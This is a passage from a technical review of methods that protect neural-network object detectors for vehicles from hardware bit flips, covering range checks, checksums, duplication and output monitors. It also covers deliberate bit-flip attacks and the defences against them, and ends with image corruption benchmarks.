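The extra checks in step 2 matter because each layer has its own bounds. Suppose one activation function has an upper bound of 10 and the next has 1,000. Between them, a pooling step keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, and a fault there turns a 2 into 1,026. Without a check after pooling, the next convolution spreads this number across all its feature maps, and the next activation function only lowers it to 1,000. A check after pooling lowers it to 10 before it spreads.

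With lower and upper bounds $T_{\mathrm{low}}$ and $T_{\mathrm{up}}$, Ranger moves an outlier to the nearest bound:

$$r_{\mathrm{Ranger}}(x)=\begin{cases}T_{\mathrm{up}} & \text{if } x>T_{\mathrm{up}}\\ T_{\mathrm{low}} & \text{if } x<T_{\mathrm{low}}\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Clipper, which goes back to *FT-ClipAct* (2019), sets it to zero:

$$r_{\mathrm{Clipper}}(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x>T_{\mathrm{up}} \text{ or } x<T_{\mathrm{low}}\\ x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

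For example, suppose a layer with bounds of 0 and 10 should output 1, 4, 0, 9 and 2. Flipping the second exponent bit of the 4 turns it into 7.4 × 10¹⁹.

| Protection | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 7.4 × 10¹⁹, 0, 9, 2 |
| Ranger | 1, 10, 0, 9, 2 |
| Clipper | 1, 0, 0, 9, 2 |
| Backflip | 1, 2, 0, 9, 2 |

Ranger is off by 6 and Clipper by 4, but Ranger would have been closer if the flip had hit the 9. With a lower bound of zero, Clipper makes the smaller error whenever the original value was less than half the upper bound, as it usually is.

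The choice between setting out-of-range values to the upper bound and setting them to zero matters more for weight faults, which can push a whole feature map out of range. Ranger then sets the whole map to the upper bound, as if the filter's pattern appeared at full strength everywhere in the image. Clipper sets the map to zero, and a network can often still work with one map missing.

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) introduced Backflip, which uses the size of a corrupted value to guess which bit flipped. A value more than 2⁶⁴ times the upper bound can only come from a flip of the top exponent bit, so the original was below 2, and Backflip substitutes 0. It replaces values between twice the bound and that limit with 2, as in the table. A value between the bound and twice the bound was probably large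 before the flip, so Backflip sets it to the bound.

Geissler and colleagues also tried feature-map averaging, which replaces an outlier with the average value at the same position in the layer's undamaged feature maps. The idea is that the maps partly duplicate one another, so the undamaged ones can be used to roughly estimate the correct value.

### Results on image classifiers

Geissler and colleagues tested these methods on three FP32 image classifiers (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet). They first checked for out-of-range values but left them in place. With one random bit flip per image, range checking detected at least 98.9% of the faults that silently changed the classification, for every network and for both weight and neuron faults.

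Its precision was also above 0.99 for weight faults, but it fell to 0.82 for neuron faults in VGG-16, meaning that nearly one alarm in five came from a fault that left the classification correct. These false alarms do little harm if the check only replaces a number, but they matter if each alarm stops the vehicle.

In the second part of the study, the checks replaced the outliers, and all faults hit the sign or exponent bits. Ten simultaneous weight faults made the unprotected networks misclassify at least half of the images they would otherwise have classified correctly. Clipper, Backflip and feature-map averaging cut silent errors from weight faults more than 50-fold, to about 1% or less. Clipper and Backflip worked best against neuron faults, cutting silent errors more than 38-fold, to below 0.5%. Ranger was much less effective against weight faults, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet.

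They also retrained ResNet-50 to classify road users in traffic-camera images. After weight faults, the most common dangerous error was labelling a pedestrian as a car. Clipper and Backflip prevented more than 99% of these errors.

Chen and colleagues had found a similar benefit for Ranger when faults occur in intermediate values. Ranger lowered the rate of silent errors from 14.92% to 0.44% in six classifiers, but only from 23.76% to 2.49% in two networks that output a steering angle. A classifier is right as long as the correct class has the highest score, whereas a steering angle, like a bounding box's coordinates, has to be close to the correct value. Results from classifiers therefore probably overstate how well range restriction protects a detector.

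The checks add little computation. Ranger increased the number of arithmetic operations by 0.53% on average and the mean running time by 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 ms. *Comparing Application-Level Hardening Techniques for Neural Networks on GPUs* (2025) reports higher overheads on five small classifiers, up to 7.54% for Ranger and 3.52% for a version of Clipper. For a detector with 33 ms per frame, 7.54% is about 2.5 ms.

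Range restriction masked at most 58% of the faults in that comparison, while Chen and colleagues put Ranger's coverage at 97%. One likely reason is that the faults differed. Chen and colleagues mainly flipped single bits in intermediate values, whereas the comparison used both bit flips in weights and simulated defects in arithmetic units, which corrupt whole blocks of a matrix multiplication.

### Detectors with attention layers

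In a convolutional network, an activation function follows nearly every layer, so checking values at these functions catches an outlier before it spreads far. An attention block, by contrast, contains several linear layers, which compute weighted sums, without a ReLU after each one. Its nonlinear step is softmax, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

A check after softmax is of little use because the outputs always lie between 0 and 1. If a fault raises one score to 10¹⁹, softmax gives that position a weight of 1 and all others 0, which are both normal values. Tighter bounds would interfere with the attention. By the time the data reach the next ReLU, the error may have affected features from the whole image.

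*Global Clipper* addresses this by adding checks to the linear layers inside attention blocks. In the two transformer detectors it covers, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, each block has four such layers:

- The sampling offsets determine where in the image to look.
- The attention weights determine how much each of these places counts.
- The value projection transforms the features found there.
- The output projection combines the results.

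The bounds again come from 20% of the training images. The checks replace outliers, infinity and NaN with zero. NaN needs its own rule because it is neither above nor below any bound, so an ordinary comparison lets it through.

The experiments ran about 3.3 million inferences in total on these two detectors and two convolutional ones, YOLOv3 and SSD, using the COCO, KITTI and BDD100K datasets. The study reports a rate of faulty detections, which combines the two IVMOD rates.

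In DINO-DETR, Global Clipper reduced faulty detections to almost 0% for neuron faults and to less than about 3% for weight faults, outperforming Ranger and Clipper applied only at the activation functions. On KITTI, weight faults lowered AP50 from 86.9% to 81.6%, and the checks fully restored it, though some images may still have incorrect detections.

Lite-DETR, which has a different attention mechanism, did not respond as well. A hybrid method, which sets outliers to zero at the activation functions but moves them to the nearest bound in the linear layers, reduced the rate of faulty detections caused by neuron faults from 4.5% to 0.5%. These rates cover only flips in the sign and exponent bits, which are 9 of the 32. If flips in the other bits are harmless, the rates for a flip in a random bit are about 1.3% and 0.14%.

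Checks on the value and output projections, along with those at the activation functions, protected about as well as checks on all four linear layers, with half as many extra checks per block. However, the test injected faults only into the sampling offsets at the start of the block, so it provides little evidence about faults that begin later in the block.

For YOLOv3 and SSD, ordinary Clipper worked better than Ranger, which agrees with the results on classifiers. In *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply range checks only to nonlinear steps such as softmax and protect the linear layers with checksums, which the next section explains.

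### Building the limits into the network

Instead of adding checks to a finished network, designers can train one whose values are limited from the start. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, made four changes to a ResNet classifier and called the result DieHardNet:

- ReLU6, which cuts off everything above 6, replaces ReLU.
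- The activation function comes before batch normalisation, the step that rescales a layer's values, so that an outlier is cut off before it can distort the rescaling.
- During training, faults corrupt the output of a randomly chosen convolutional layer for 75% of the images, and the errors grow larger as training proceeds.
- A filter removes NaN values.

The faults used in training imitate the blocks of wrong values seen in beam tests. Training with single wrong values did not make the network more reliable, but training with blocks alone worked as well as training with a mixture of error types.

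In a test that corrupted GPU instructions, DieHardNet reduced the share of faults that changed the classification from 10.65% to 0.10% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. The claim that DieHardNet has up to 100 times fewer critical errors comes from this result, but 0.10% of the 2,000 injections per configuration is about two errors, so the exact factor is very uncertain. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the rate fell from 10.53% to 1.80%, about a sixfold reduction.

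Gains in a neutron beam were smaller. Critical errors fell by a factor of 3.5 on an older GPU and, on a newer one, by a factor of 1.2 without error-correcting code (ECC) and 2.7 with it. DieHardNet added no inference time, and its accuracy without faults was 91.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.2% for the original network. The main drawback is that engineers have to train the network from scratch, so they can't harden an existing detector this way. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested DieHardNet only on classification.

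Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025) examined the activation function by itself in *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection*. Their network performs segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel of a driving scene. They compared ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and the hard sigmoid, which approximates it with straight lines:

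$$\mathrm{HSig}(x)=\min\left(\max\left(\tfrac{x}{6}+0.5,\,0\right),\,1\right).$$

In the table, the error rate is the average share of pixels whose class changes after one bit flip in a parameter. The last two columns give the accuracy and speed of the compressed 8-bit networks on an embedded board.

| Activation function | Error rate, FP32 | Error rate, compressed INT8 | Weighted IoU | Frames per second |
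|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 4.21% | 0.76% | 88.4% | 22.7 |
| Sigmoid | 2.55% | 0.14% | 81.0% | 0.6 |
| Hard sigmoid | 2.30% | 0.24% | 80.7% | 19.8 |

The sigmoid is slow because the board's accelerator can't compute it. The hard sigmoid lowers the weighted IoU by nearly 8 percentage points in normal operation. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues consider it a good compromise, but it would be a bad one for most vehicles, because a soft error may occur only once in many years. Switching the ReLU network to compressed INT8 lowered its error rate more than replacing ReLU did in FP32.

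Weight scaling limits the weights instead of the intermediate values. In *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling*, Fuengfusin and Tamukoh (2024) multiply all the weights in a layer by a constant $c$ before storing them, and divide by $c$ after reading them. They choose $c$ so that the largest stored weight is just below 2.

Suppose a layer's largest weight is 0.5, so the scaling factor $c$ is about 3.94. A weight of 0.1 is then stored as 0.394 in an 8-bit fixed-point format. If the bit worth 1 flips, the stored number becomes 1.394, which gives 0.35 after division by $c$. Without scaling, the same flip would turn 0.1 into 1.1. Because the stored numbers can't go beyond about ±2, no flip can make a weight much larger than the layer's largest normal weight.

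In tests where one bit in 10,000 flipped at random, an 8-bit ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 14.4% without scaling and 68.8% with it on ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark. Its accuracy without faults was 72.3%. In FP32 and FP16, the method works only if something else protects the top exponent bit.

The 8-bit result also depends on starting from a format with the same fixed range for every layer. Ordinary INT8 quantisation already fits the scale to the weights, which provides much the same protection, so weight scaling would probably add little to a detector quantised this way. Fuengfusin and Tamukoh tested only image classifiers.

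### Errors within the range and valid values outside it

If the flip in the five-number example had hit the top exponent bit, the 4 would have become almost 0. No range check can detect this, because 0 is a normal value. The network usually tolerates one missing value, but losing a group of 32 changed the output in 4% of the YOLOv3 injections described in the previous section.

The bounds can also be very wide. In VGG-16, the largest normal value ranges from about 20 in one layer to 360 in another. With a bound of 360, a fault can change a value from 3 to 300 without triggering the check.

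Checks don't help in the last layer either, since its values directly determine the result. Chen and colleagues left it out of their fault injections and suggest duplicating its calculations, which takes little extra compute because the layer holds only 0.0047% of the values in VGG-16. A detector's final layers output hundreds of thousands of numbers, compared with 1,000 for an ImageNet classifier. A score there that jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 stays within the normal range but makes the detector report an object that doesn't exist.

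The opposite problem occurs when a valid image produces values outside the bounds. When Chen and colleagues ran VGG-16 without faults on 50,000 new images, this happened for five of them. Moving the values to the bound, as Ranger does, did not reduce accuracy, but setting them to zero, as Clipper does, made the network misclassify three of the five. Clipper is better at repairing faults, but Ranger does less harm on unusual images. For a detector, such an image might show a rare scene in which missing an object is dangerous.

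At a rate of five images in 50,000, a camera running at 30 frames per second would produce an out-of-range frame about every six minutes, whereas soft errors are typically years apart. Nearly all alarms would then come from unusual images. Geissler and colleagues made sure that none of their test images exceeded the bounds without a fault, so their precision figures don't reflect this. With so many false alarms, an out-of-range value is a poor reason to stop a car, although it is still a good reason to replace the value.

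Tighter bounds catch more faults but also cut off more valid values. In one of the steering networks, Chen and colleagues lowered the bound from the maximum to the 99.9th percentile of the recorded values. This reduced the share of faults that changed the steering angle by more than 120 degrees from 2.23% to 0.27%. Without faults, the average error rose only from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, but the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, rose by 41%. They call the loss of accuracy marginal, though the 41% rise means that some frames must have become much worse.

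### Little left to catch in INT8

Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work on 8-bit networks too, but did not test this. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) tested it on six small and medium-sized classifiers in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's bounds were identical to the limits of the 8-bit range, so quantisation had already cut off every value that Ranger would have caught.

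One study examines deliberate bit flips in the few numbers that an INT8 network stores in higher precision. These are mainly biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, and they usually have 32 bits. In ResNet-18, one random flip in these numbers lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while a flip in the 8-bit weights typically had no effect. A flip in a high bit of a bias pushes a whole feature map to the limit of its range for every image. Ranger doesn't correct this because the limit is itself a valid value. The attack succeeded as often with Ranger as without it.

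Abumandour and colleagues then tried separate bounds for each feature map after every operation. This reduced the attack's success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8% to 66.5%, but the attack still succeeded in at least 96.8% of runs on five other networks. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, who tested random bit flips, also found that only the biases remained sensitive after quantisation.

Random flips rarely hit a bias, because the 8-bit weights make up as much as 99.8% of a network's parameter bits. Adding Ranger to a detector that runs entirely in INT8 would therefore slow it down and probably bring almost no benefit. Storing a second copy of the biases would take little memory and protect the parameters that matter most. Range restriction is still useful for detectors that run in FP32 or BF16, and for any floating-point layers in an otherwise 8-bit detector.

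## Checksums, duplication and run-time monitors

Range checks miss any wrong value that falls within the normal range, and on an INT8 chip nearly all of them do. Catching these errors requires redundancy, meaning extra bits, checksums or copies that must agree with the original.

### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores a few check bits with every word of data. Each check bit covers a different group of bits and makes the number of ones in that group even. When one bit flips, the count becomes odd in exactly the groups that contain it. Each bit belongs to a different combination of groups, so the memory controller can identify the flipped bit and flip it back. A final check bit covers the whole word. If two bits flip, the number of ones in the whole word is still even but some groups are odd, so the controller detects the error but can't locate it.

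The common error-correcting code adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, an overhead of 12.5%. Three flips in one word can produce the same check result as a single flip elsewhere, and the controller then changes a correct bit. Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, point out that the overhead of stronger codes grows in proportion to the number of flips they can correct. For a 64-bit word, correcting each flip requires about 7 check bits, so correcting four takes 28, or 44% more memory.

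ECC doesn't catch arithmetic errors. When a multiplication gives a wrong product, the memory stores it with check bits that match, so ECC treats the wrong value as correct.

### Checking a multiplication by its sums

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) checks the arithmetic itself. Convolutions and attention layers consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and there are two ways to calculate the column sums of a product. Take

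$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first way is to add up the columns of the product, which gives 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. The second is to add up the columns of $A$, which gives (4, 6), and multiply this row by $B$, which gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. The two results must agree because adding the rows of $A$ before multiplying is the same as adding the rows of the product afterwards.

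If a fault flips one bit of the 43 and turns it into 47, the first column of the product adds up to 66 instead of 62, so the check fails. A range check would have missed this error, since 47 is smaller than 50, a correct entry elsewhere in the product.

A weighted sum can also locate the error, as Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *FT-Transformer*. If the second row counts double, the first column should give 19 + 2 × 43 = 105, but it gives 113. The weighted sum is too high by 8 and the plain sum by 4. Dividing 8 by 4 gives 2, so the error is in the second row, and subtracting 4 from that row's entry corrects it.

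The check adds little computation for large matrices. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications, and the extra row of sums adds only $n^2$. With $n = 256$, that is 0.4% more multiplications, plus some additions.

The checksum misses errors of +4 and −4 in the same column because they cancel out. It also misses a weight that was already wrong when the chip calculated the sums, because both sides of the comparison contain the same error. Engineers can avoid this second problem by calculating the weight sums before deployment and storing them.

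Checksums work only for linear steps. ReLU, for example, turns 5 and −3, which add up to 2, into 5 and 0, which add up to 5. In an attention layer, the nonlinear softmax sits between two matrix multiplications. Dai and colleagues combine checksums for the multiplications with range limits for parts of the softmax, within a single GPU program. Attention takes 13.9% longer on average as a result.

### Rounding and overflow

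In floating point, the two ways of calculating a sum rarely agree to the last digit, because the chip rounds after every step. In FP32, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The check therefore needs a tolerance. If it is too tight, fault-free runs trigger alarms, and if it is too loose, real errors pass. The errors that pass are small compared with the sums, and the network usually tolerates them.

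Integer arithmetic is exact, so the sums have to match completely. But they can be far too large for an INT8 input. For example, 16 weights of 100 add up to 1,600. *TR-ABFT* (Hua, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes two solutions for accelerators in space. One splits the sum into smaller pieces. The other keeps only the remainder after division by 239, which fits into eight bits if it runs from −119 to 119. For 1,600 the remainder is −73, because 1,600 = 7 × 239 − 73.

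A remainder check misses any error that is a multiple of the divisor. With a divisor of 255, for example, it would miss two bit flips that add 256 and subtract 1, because the total change is 255. With 239 as the divisor, no two flips at different positions in a 32-bit number can produce a change that is a multiple of the divisor. Two flips at the same position in different entries of a column can still cancel out.

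On a 16 × 16 array of arithmetic units, the checks added 6.37% to 24.61% to the computation for the classifier ResNet and two detectors, YOLOv8 and the transformer-based RT-DETR. The checks run on the existing arithmetic units, so the chip's layout doesn't have to change. The scheme detects errors but doesn't correct them.

### Protecting every step on a microcontroller

Small drones often carry ordinary microcontrollers, which have no parallel units to run checks alongside the main computation. In *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications*, Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues (2023) protect each kind of layer with the lowest-overhead method they could find.

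Standard algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) checks both columns and rows. In a fully connected layer, which multiplies a matrix of weights by a single column of inputs, the row check repeats the entire multiplication. Sharif and colleagues therefore use only the column check, with sums calculated in advance. For a layer with 128 inputs and 128 outputs, the check adds 256 multiplications to the layer's 16,384.

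The sums need suitable weighting. If an input feeds two outputs with weights of 3 and −3, an error in that input raises one output as much as it lowers the other, so a plain sum stays the same. Counting one output twice reveals the error.

After each sum, the network adds a bias, rescales the result to 8 bits and clips it. Checksums don't cover this post-processing, so the program does it twice and compares the results. It also reads each stored value back to check that it went to the right address.

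In simulation, Sharif and colleagues flipped random bits in the processor's registers, 200,000 times for each version of each network. For an image classifier, the rate of silent errors fell from 27.8% to 0.07%, with 14.4% more running time. For a network of fully connected layers, it fell from 35.5% to 0.19%, with 10.5% more running time, compared with 135.8% more for a combination of older methods. These error rates account for a slower program's longer exposure to particle strikes.

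A lighter version protects only the predicted class. It reduced the extra time for the image classifier to 5.9%, and wrong classifications stayed at about 0.001%. But silent errors in the output values rose to 1.5%, so this version is a poor choice for a detector, which must also output accurate box coordinates.

### Duplicating all or part of the network

Comparing two copies of a calculation reveals an error when their results differ. With three copies, a majority vote can also correct the result, as in the triplicated circuit that Brown tested on the Versal. But voting doesn't repair a lasting fault, so a second fault can later leave two of the three copies faulty.

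Baek and colleagues save resources by duplicating only the most important kernels, the small grids of weights in a convolutional layer. One ranking adds up the absolute values of a kernel's weights, and another estimates how strongly each feature map affects the network's error. Kernel recovery averages each original kernel with its copy before using the result. Feature-map recovery calculates a feature map from each and averages the maps, which also reduces the effect of errors in the calculation.

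The tests used SSD detectors with half of the kernels duplicated. On an NVIDIA Xavier, a computer for vehicles, SSD-MobileNet took 36.68 ms per image without protection, 37.03 ms with kernel recovery and 51.43 ms with feature-map recovery. In a separate test with a thermal camera, setting 1% of the weights and 1% of the intermediate values to zero lowered mean average precision from 0.49 to 0.26. The two methods raised it to 0.36 and 0.37.

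These results are little evidence about soft errors, because the faults tested were tens of thousands of weights, one percent of the total, all set to zero at once. Averaging 0.8 with zero gives 0.4, which a network may tolerate, but a flipped exponent bit can turn a weight into a number like 10³⁷, and averaging that with 0.8 gives 5 × 10³⁶. To handle such an error, the computer would have to compare the two copies and discard the implausible one.

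Chip designers can also protect only selected parts of the hardware. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues assessed Arm's Ethos-U55, an NPU for small devices, against ASIL D, the strictest level of the automotive safety standard. They found that duplicating a few blocks and using sturdier storage cells in others was enough to meet the ASIL D target for soft errors. This made the chip 38% larger, whereas duplicating everything would make it about 100% larger.

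### Monitors that judge a whole inference

A monitor can also examine the network's output and estimate whether a fault has affected it. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) does this for image classifiers, using a small second network that takes the list of class scores as input.

The method relies on patterns in these scores. In one example, a bit flip made a network classify a handwritten 5 as a 7. When the fault-free network classifies a real 7, the score for "6" is normally the lowest, but here it was among the highest. The monitor learns such patterns from the scores of fault-free runs and runs with one flipped bit, labelled by whether the classification was still correct.

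Across five classifiers, the monitor was correct in 89.7% to 96.4% of cases and added only about 1% to the number of parameters. It missed 4.6% to 8.6% of the errors and raised false alarms in 2.6% to 12% of the harmless cases. At 30 frames per second, that would mean about 0.8 false alarms per second for the best network and 3.6 for the worst. Half of the harmless test cases contained a fault that hadn't changed the predicted class, so the rate for a fault-free network may differ.

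Waiting for several alarms in a row would filter out some false alarms and still catch a flipped weight, which affects every frame until the computer reloads it. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about every 19 seconds at a false-alarm rate of 12% and every half hour at 2.6%, but they probably cluster too because consecutive frames look alike.

Adapting the idea to detectors isn't straightforward. A monitor could check the class scores of each predicted box, but it would not catch a pedestrian the detector missed, because there would be no box to check.

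Another approach is to run an ensemble of networks on the same image and treat disagreement between them as a sign of a doubtful result. Running several complete networks takes a lot of computation, so a budding ensemble shares one backbone and duplicates only the detection layers. *Situation Monitor* (2024) extends this design, first developed for YOLOv3 and SSD, to the transformer detector DINO-DETR, and trains the two sets of layers to be diverse. The ensemble in *How To Effectively Train An Ensemble Of Faster R-CNN Object Detectors* (2023) shares one region proposal network among several prediction heads, then merges and compares their boxes. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) estimates uncertainty in DETR-type detectors more efficiently.

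All three are meant mainly for unfamiliar scenes or uncertain detections, but they could also reveal some hardware faults. A bit flip in one set of detection layers leaves the other set working, so their outputs differ. But a flip in the shared backbone sends the same corrupted features to both sets, which may then make the same mistake.

### When an attacker chooses the bits

Attackers can also flip bits deliberately, either by disturbing the chip physically or by running software that disturbs memory cells it has no permission to change. Rahaman and colleagues cite an attack on an 8-bit ResNet-18 in which 13 flips among 93 million bits lowered the accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. By contrast, random flips in 8-bit weights rarely do harm. The driving simulations by Zhao and colleagues showed a similar gap between random and chosen flips.

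Success rates measured on random flips therefore don't apply to attacks. A defence that stops 99% of harmful random flips makes failures a hundred times rarer, but an attacker can look for the flips in the remaining 1%. ECC has the same weakness, because an attacker can put more flips into one word than the code can correct or even detect. Where two flips trigger a restart, an attacker can also use them to shut the detector down.

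Checksums also have to be stronger, since an attacker can choose changes that leave a plain sum the same. A cryptographic digest, a short value computed from all the weights, can detect such changes because nobody knows a practical way to alter the data without changing a modern digest. Computing a digest over millions of weights takes time, so the computer would have to do it in the background and might use corrupted weights for a while.

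Rahaman and colleagues review several other defences, each with a drawback:

- Training with flipped bits makes a network more tolerant, but it doesn't reveal an attack in progress.
- Networks with one-bit weights limit the damage from each flip, but they can lose accuracy.
- Scrambling the layout of the memory makes a particular bit harder to hit, until the attacker works out the layout.
- Extra protection for the most sensitive weights costs little, but leaves the others exposed.

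BARE-AI checks for the effects of an attack inside the network. Counters on the chip record statistics for each layer, such as the share of values close to zero and how often extreme values occur. A small classifier compares these with statistics from fault-free runs. After an alarm, the system identifies the layers that deviate most and resets any weights in them that are unusually far from the layer's average.

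With image classifiers, BARE-AI detected 95% to 98% of flips in exponent bits, 90% to 93% in sign bits and 70% to 75% in fraction bits. It also detected at least 93.8% of attacks designed to keep the monitored statistics normal. Fifteen chosen bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, and the repair restored it to 67.4%.

The repair is much less effective when the attacker flips only the signs of large weights. After 100 such flips, it raised the accuracy of another ResNet-18 from 29.3% to 46.9%, compared with 93.1% before the attack. The average weight is near zero, so changing 0.3 to −0.3 barely changes the weight's distance from it, and the filter can't distinguish the flipped weight from an intact large one. The paper also lists recovery rates above 90% for what seem to be the same attacks. One of these rates, 93.8%, is for a network that had 81.2% accuracy before the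 attack, so it can't be ordinary accuracy.

The monitor itself could also be attacked, but it needs only a few kilobytes, so it fits in on-chip memory, which the usual software attacks on main memory don't reach. At that size, even triple redundancy is practical.

Rahaman and colleagues measured accuracy with three larger classifiers working together in software, but calculated the hardware overhead for a much smaller network on the chip, which may detect fewer attacks. They tested image classifiers and language models, not object detectors.

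### What the protection costs

The figures in the table come from different chips and networks, so they allow only a rough comparison. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Protection | Extra time | Extra memory or chip area | Extra energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC, 8 check bits per 64 | – | 12.5% memory | – |
| Checksums on an INT8 accelerator (Hua and colleagues) | 6–25% more computation | – | – |
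| Checksums and repeated post-processing on a microcontroller (Sharif and colleagues) | 11–25% | 1.5–4.8% memory | – |
| Kernel recovery, SSD-MobileNet (Baek and colleagues) | 1% | 6.4 MB | – |
| Feature-map recovery, SSD-MobileNet (Baek and colleagues) | 40% | 16.8 MB | – |
| Selective duplication in an NPU (Tyagi and colleagues) | – | 38% area | – |
| Three full copies | 200%, or little if they run in parallel | about 200% | about 200% |
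| Monitor for class scores (Cano-Páez and colleagues) | – | 0.3–1.1% more parameters | – |
| BARE-AI (Rahaman and colleagues) | 9–12% | 3.4–3.9% area | 2.4–2.6% |

Energy use is the least documented overhead. When extra checks run on the same processor, energy per frame grows roughly in proportion to running time, so 25% more time means about 25% more energy.

### After an alarm

The simplest response to an alarm is to run the network again, which works because a soft error in an intermediate value won't recur. The frame rate limits the time available for this. At 30 frames per second, a new image arrives every 33.3 ms, and the SSD-MobileNet that Baek and colleagues ran on the Xavier takes longer than that for a single run, even without protection.

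Suppose preprocessing, non-maximum suppression and tracking take 5 ms, which leaves 28.3 ms for the detector. If the checks add 25%, two full runs take 2.5 times as long as one unprotected run, so an unprotected run can take at most 11.3 ms. Checksums for each layer relax this limit because the computer needs to repeat only the layer that failed. With 50 layers of equal length, repeating one adds 2%, so an unprotected run can take 22 ms.

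A rerun doesn't help if the flipped bit is in a stored weight. Cano-Páez and colleagues therefore advise reloading the parameters first. SSD-MobileNet has 5.1 million of them, or 20.4 MB in FP32. Loading them from storage at 1 GB per second takes 20 ms, which is most of the time available for a frame. Loading them from a spare copy in main memory would be faster.

On an FPGA, the fault may be in the circuit itself. *Fast SEU Detection and Recovery in FPGA-Based AI Accelerators* (Cora, Vacca and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that distinguishes this from a fault elsewhere. The test first sends a row of ones through the array, so that each column outputs the sum of its weights. It then sends a pattern that should produce the same sum with every bit inverted. Separate accumulators also calculate the sums for comparison. The test adds three clock cycles to each matrix multiplication. Because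 it uses its own patterns, it can miss a brief error during the real calculation.

The system corrects a transient error by reloading the weights and repeating the calculation, and repairs a damaged circuit by rewriting only the affected part of the FPGA. On one board, rewriting the whole device took 13 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 180 metres. Partial rewriting was up to 900 times faster, taking as little as about 14 ms.

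If there is no time for a repair, the tracker can extrapolate from earlier frames. When a car ahead starts braking at 6 m/s², a prediction based on constant speed is off by 3 cm after 0.1 seconds, or three frames, but by 75 cm after half a second, which exceeds the planner's 0.5 m buffer. Extrapolation also can't detect a pedestrian who has just stepped into view, so the system must limit its use to a few frames.

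After that, the vehicle has to rely on another sensor, switch to a second computer or stop. If false alarms are frequent, the vehicle can't stop at the first alarm, but they do little harm when the response is a rerun that finishes within the frame time. The vehicle still has to detect obstacles while it brakes, so the fallback needs hardware that the same fault can't disable.

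## Noise, weather and damaged sensors

A detector can pass every check in the previous section and still miss everyone in view, because a chip can process a useless image without error. Darkness, fog and dirty lenses are also far more common than soft errors, and their effects last longer.

### How an image goes bad

A camera pixel counts photons, and the count fluctuates by about its square root. A pixel that collects 1,000 photons has noise of about 32, or 3% of the signal. With 45 photons, the noise is about 7, or 15%. Brightening the image afterwards amplifies the signal and the noise equally. A longer exposure collects more light but blurs anything that moves. If a cyclist crosses the image at 1,000 pixels per second, a 2 ms exposure smears the outline over 2 pixels, and a 30 ms exposure over 30.

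Fog removes contrast. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, simulate smoke and dust with the standard formula for haze,

$$I = Jt + A(1-t),$$

where $J$ is the brightness of a point without haze, $A$ the brightness of the haze and $t$ the share of light that gets through. In uniform fog, $t=e^{-\beta d}$ at distance $d$. With $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, 55% of the light gets through from 30 m away but only 25% from 70 m. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40, the wall behind it 120 and the fog 200. At 70 m the camera records 160 and 180, so a difference of 80 has shrunk to 20.

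Glare saturates pixels and erases the detail they would have recorded. Dirt or ice on the lens hides the same part of the view in every frame, so a tracker cannot fill it in from earlier frames. A single dead pixel usually matters little, because resizing the frame for the network blends it with its neighbours. At 30 frames per second, a dropped frame delays the next image by 33 ms, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 46 cm. A camera that keeps repeating its last frame is more dangerous, because each image looks normal.

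### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark applies simulated damage to a labelled test set and measures how much accuracy the detector keeps. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, defined the usual version, with 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage at five severities each. If $P_{c,s}$ is the average precision under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the relative performance under corruption is

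$$\mathrm{rPC}=\frac{1}{P_{\mathrm{clean}}}\cdot\frac{1}{N_cN_s}\sum_{c}\sum_{s}P_{c,s}.$$

Suppose a detector scores 40 on clean images, 30 and 10 under mild and strong noise, and 36 and 28 under mild and strong fog. Its average on corrupted images is 26, so its relative score is 26/40, or 65%. A second detector that falls from 50 to 30 has a lower relative score, 60%, but performs better in bad conditions, so engineers need the absolute scores too.

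On corrupted images, Faster R-CNN kept 60% of its clean score for the simple photographs of PASCAL VOC, 50% for COCO and 33% for Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with many small objects. The amount of change in the pixels was a poor predictor of how much the score fell. Impulse noise changes few pixels but harms detection far more than fog, which changes nearly every pixel but leaves local outlines intact.

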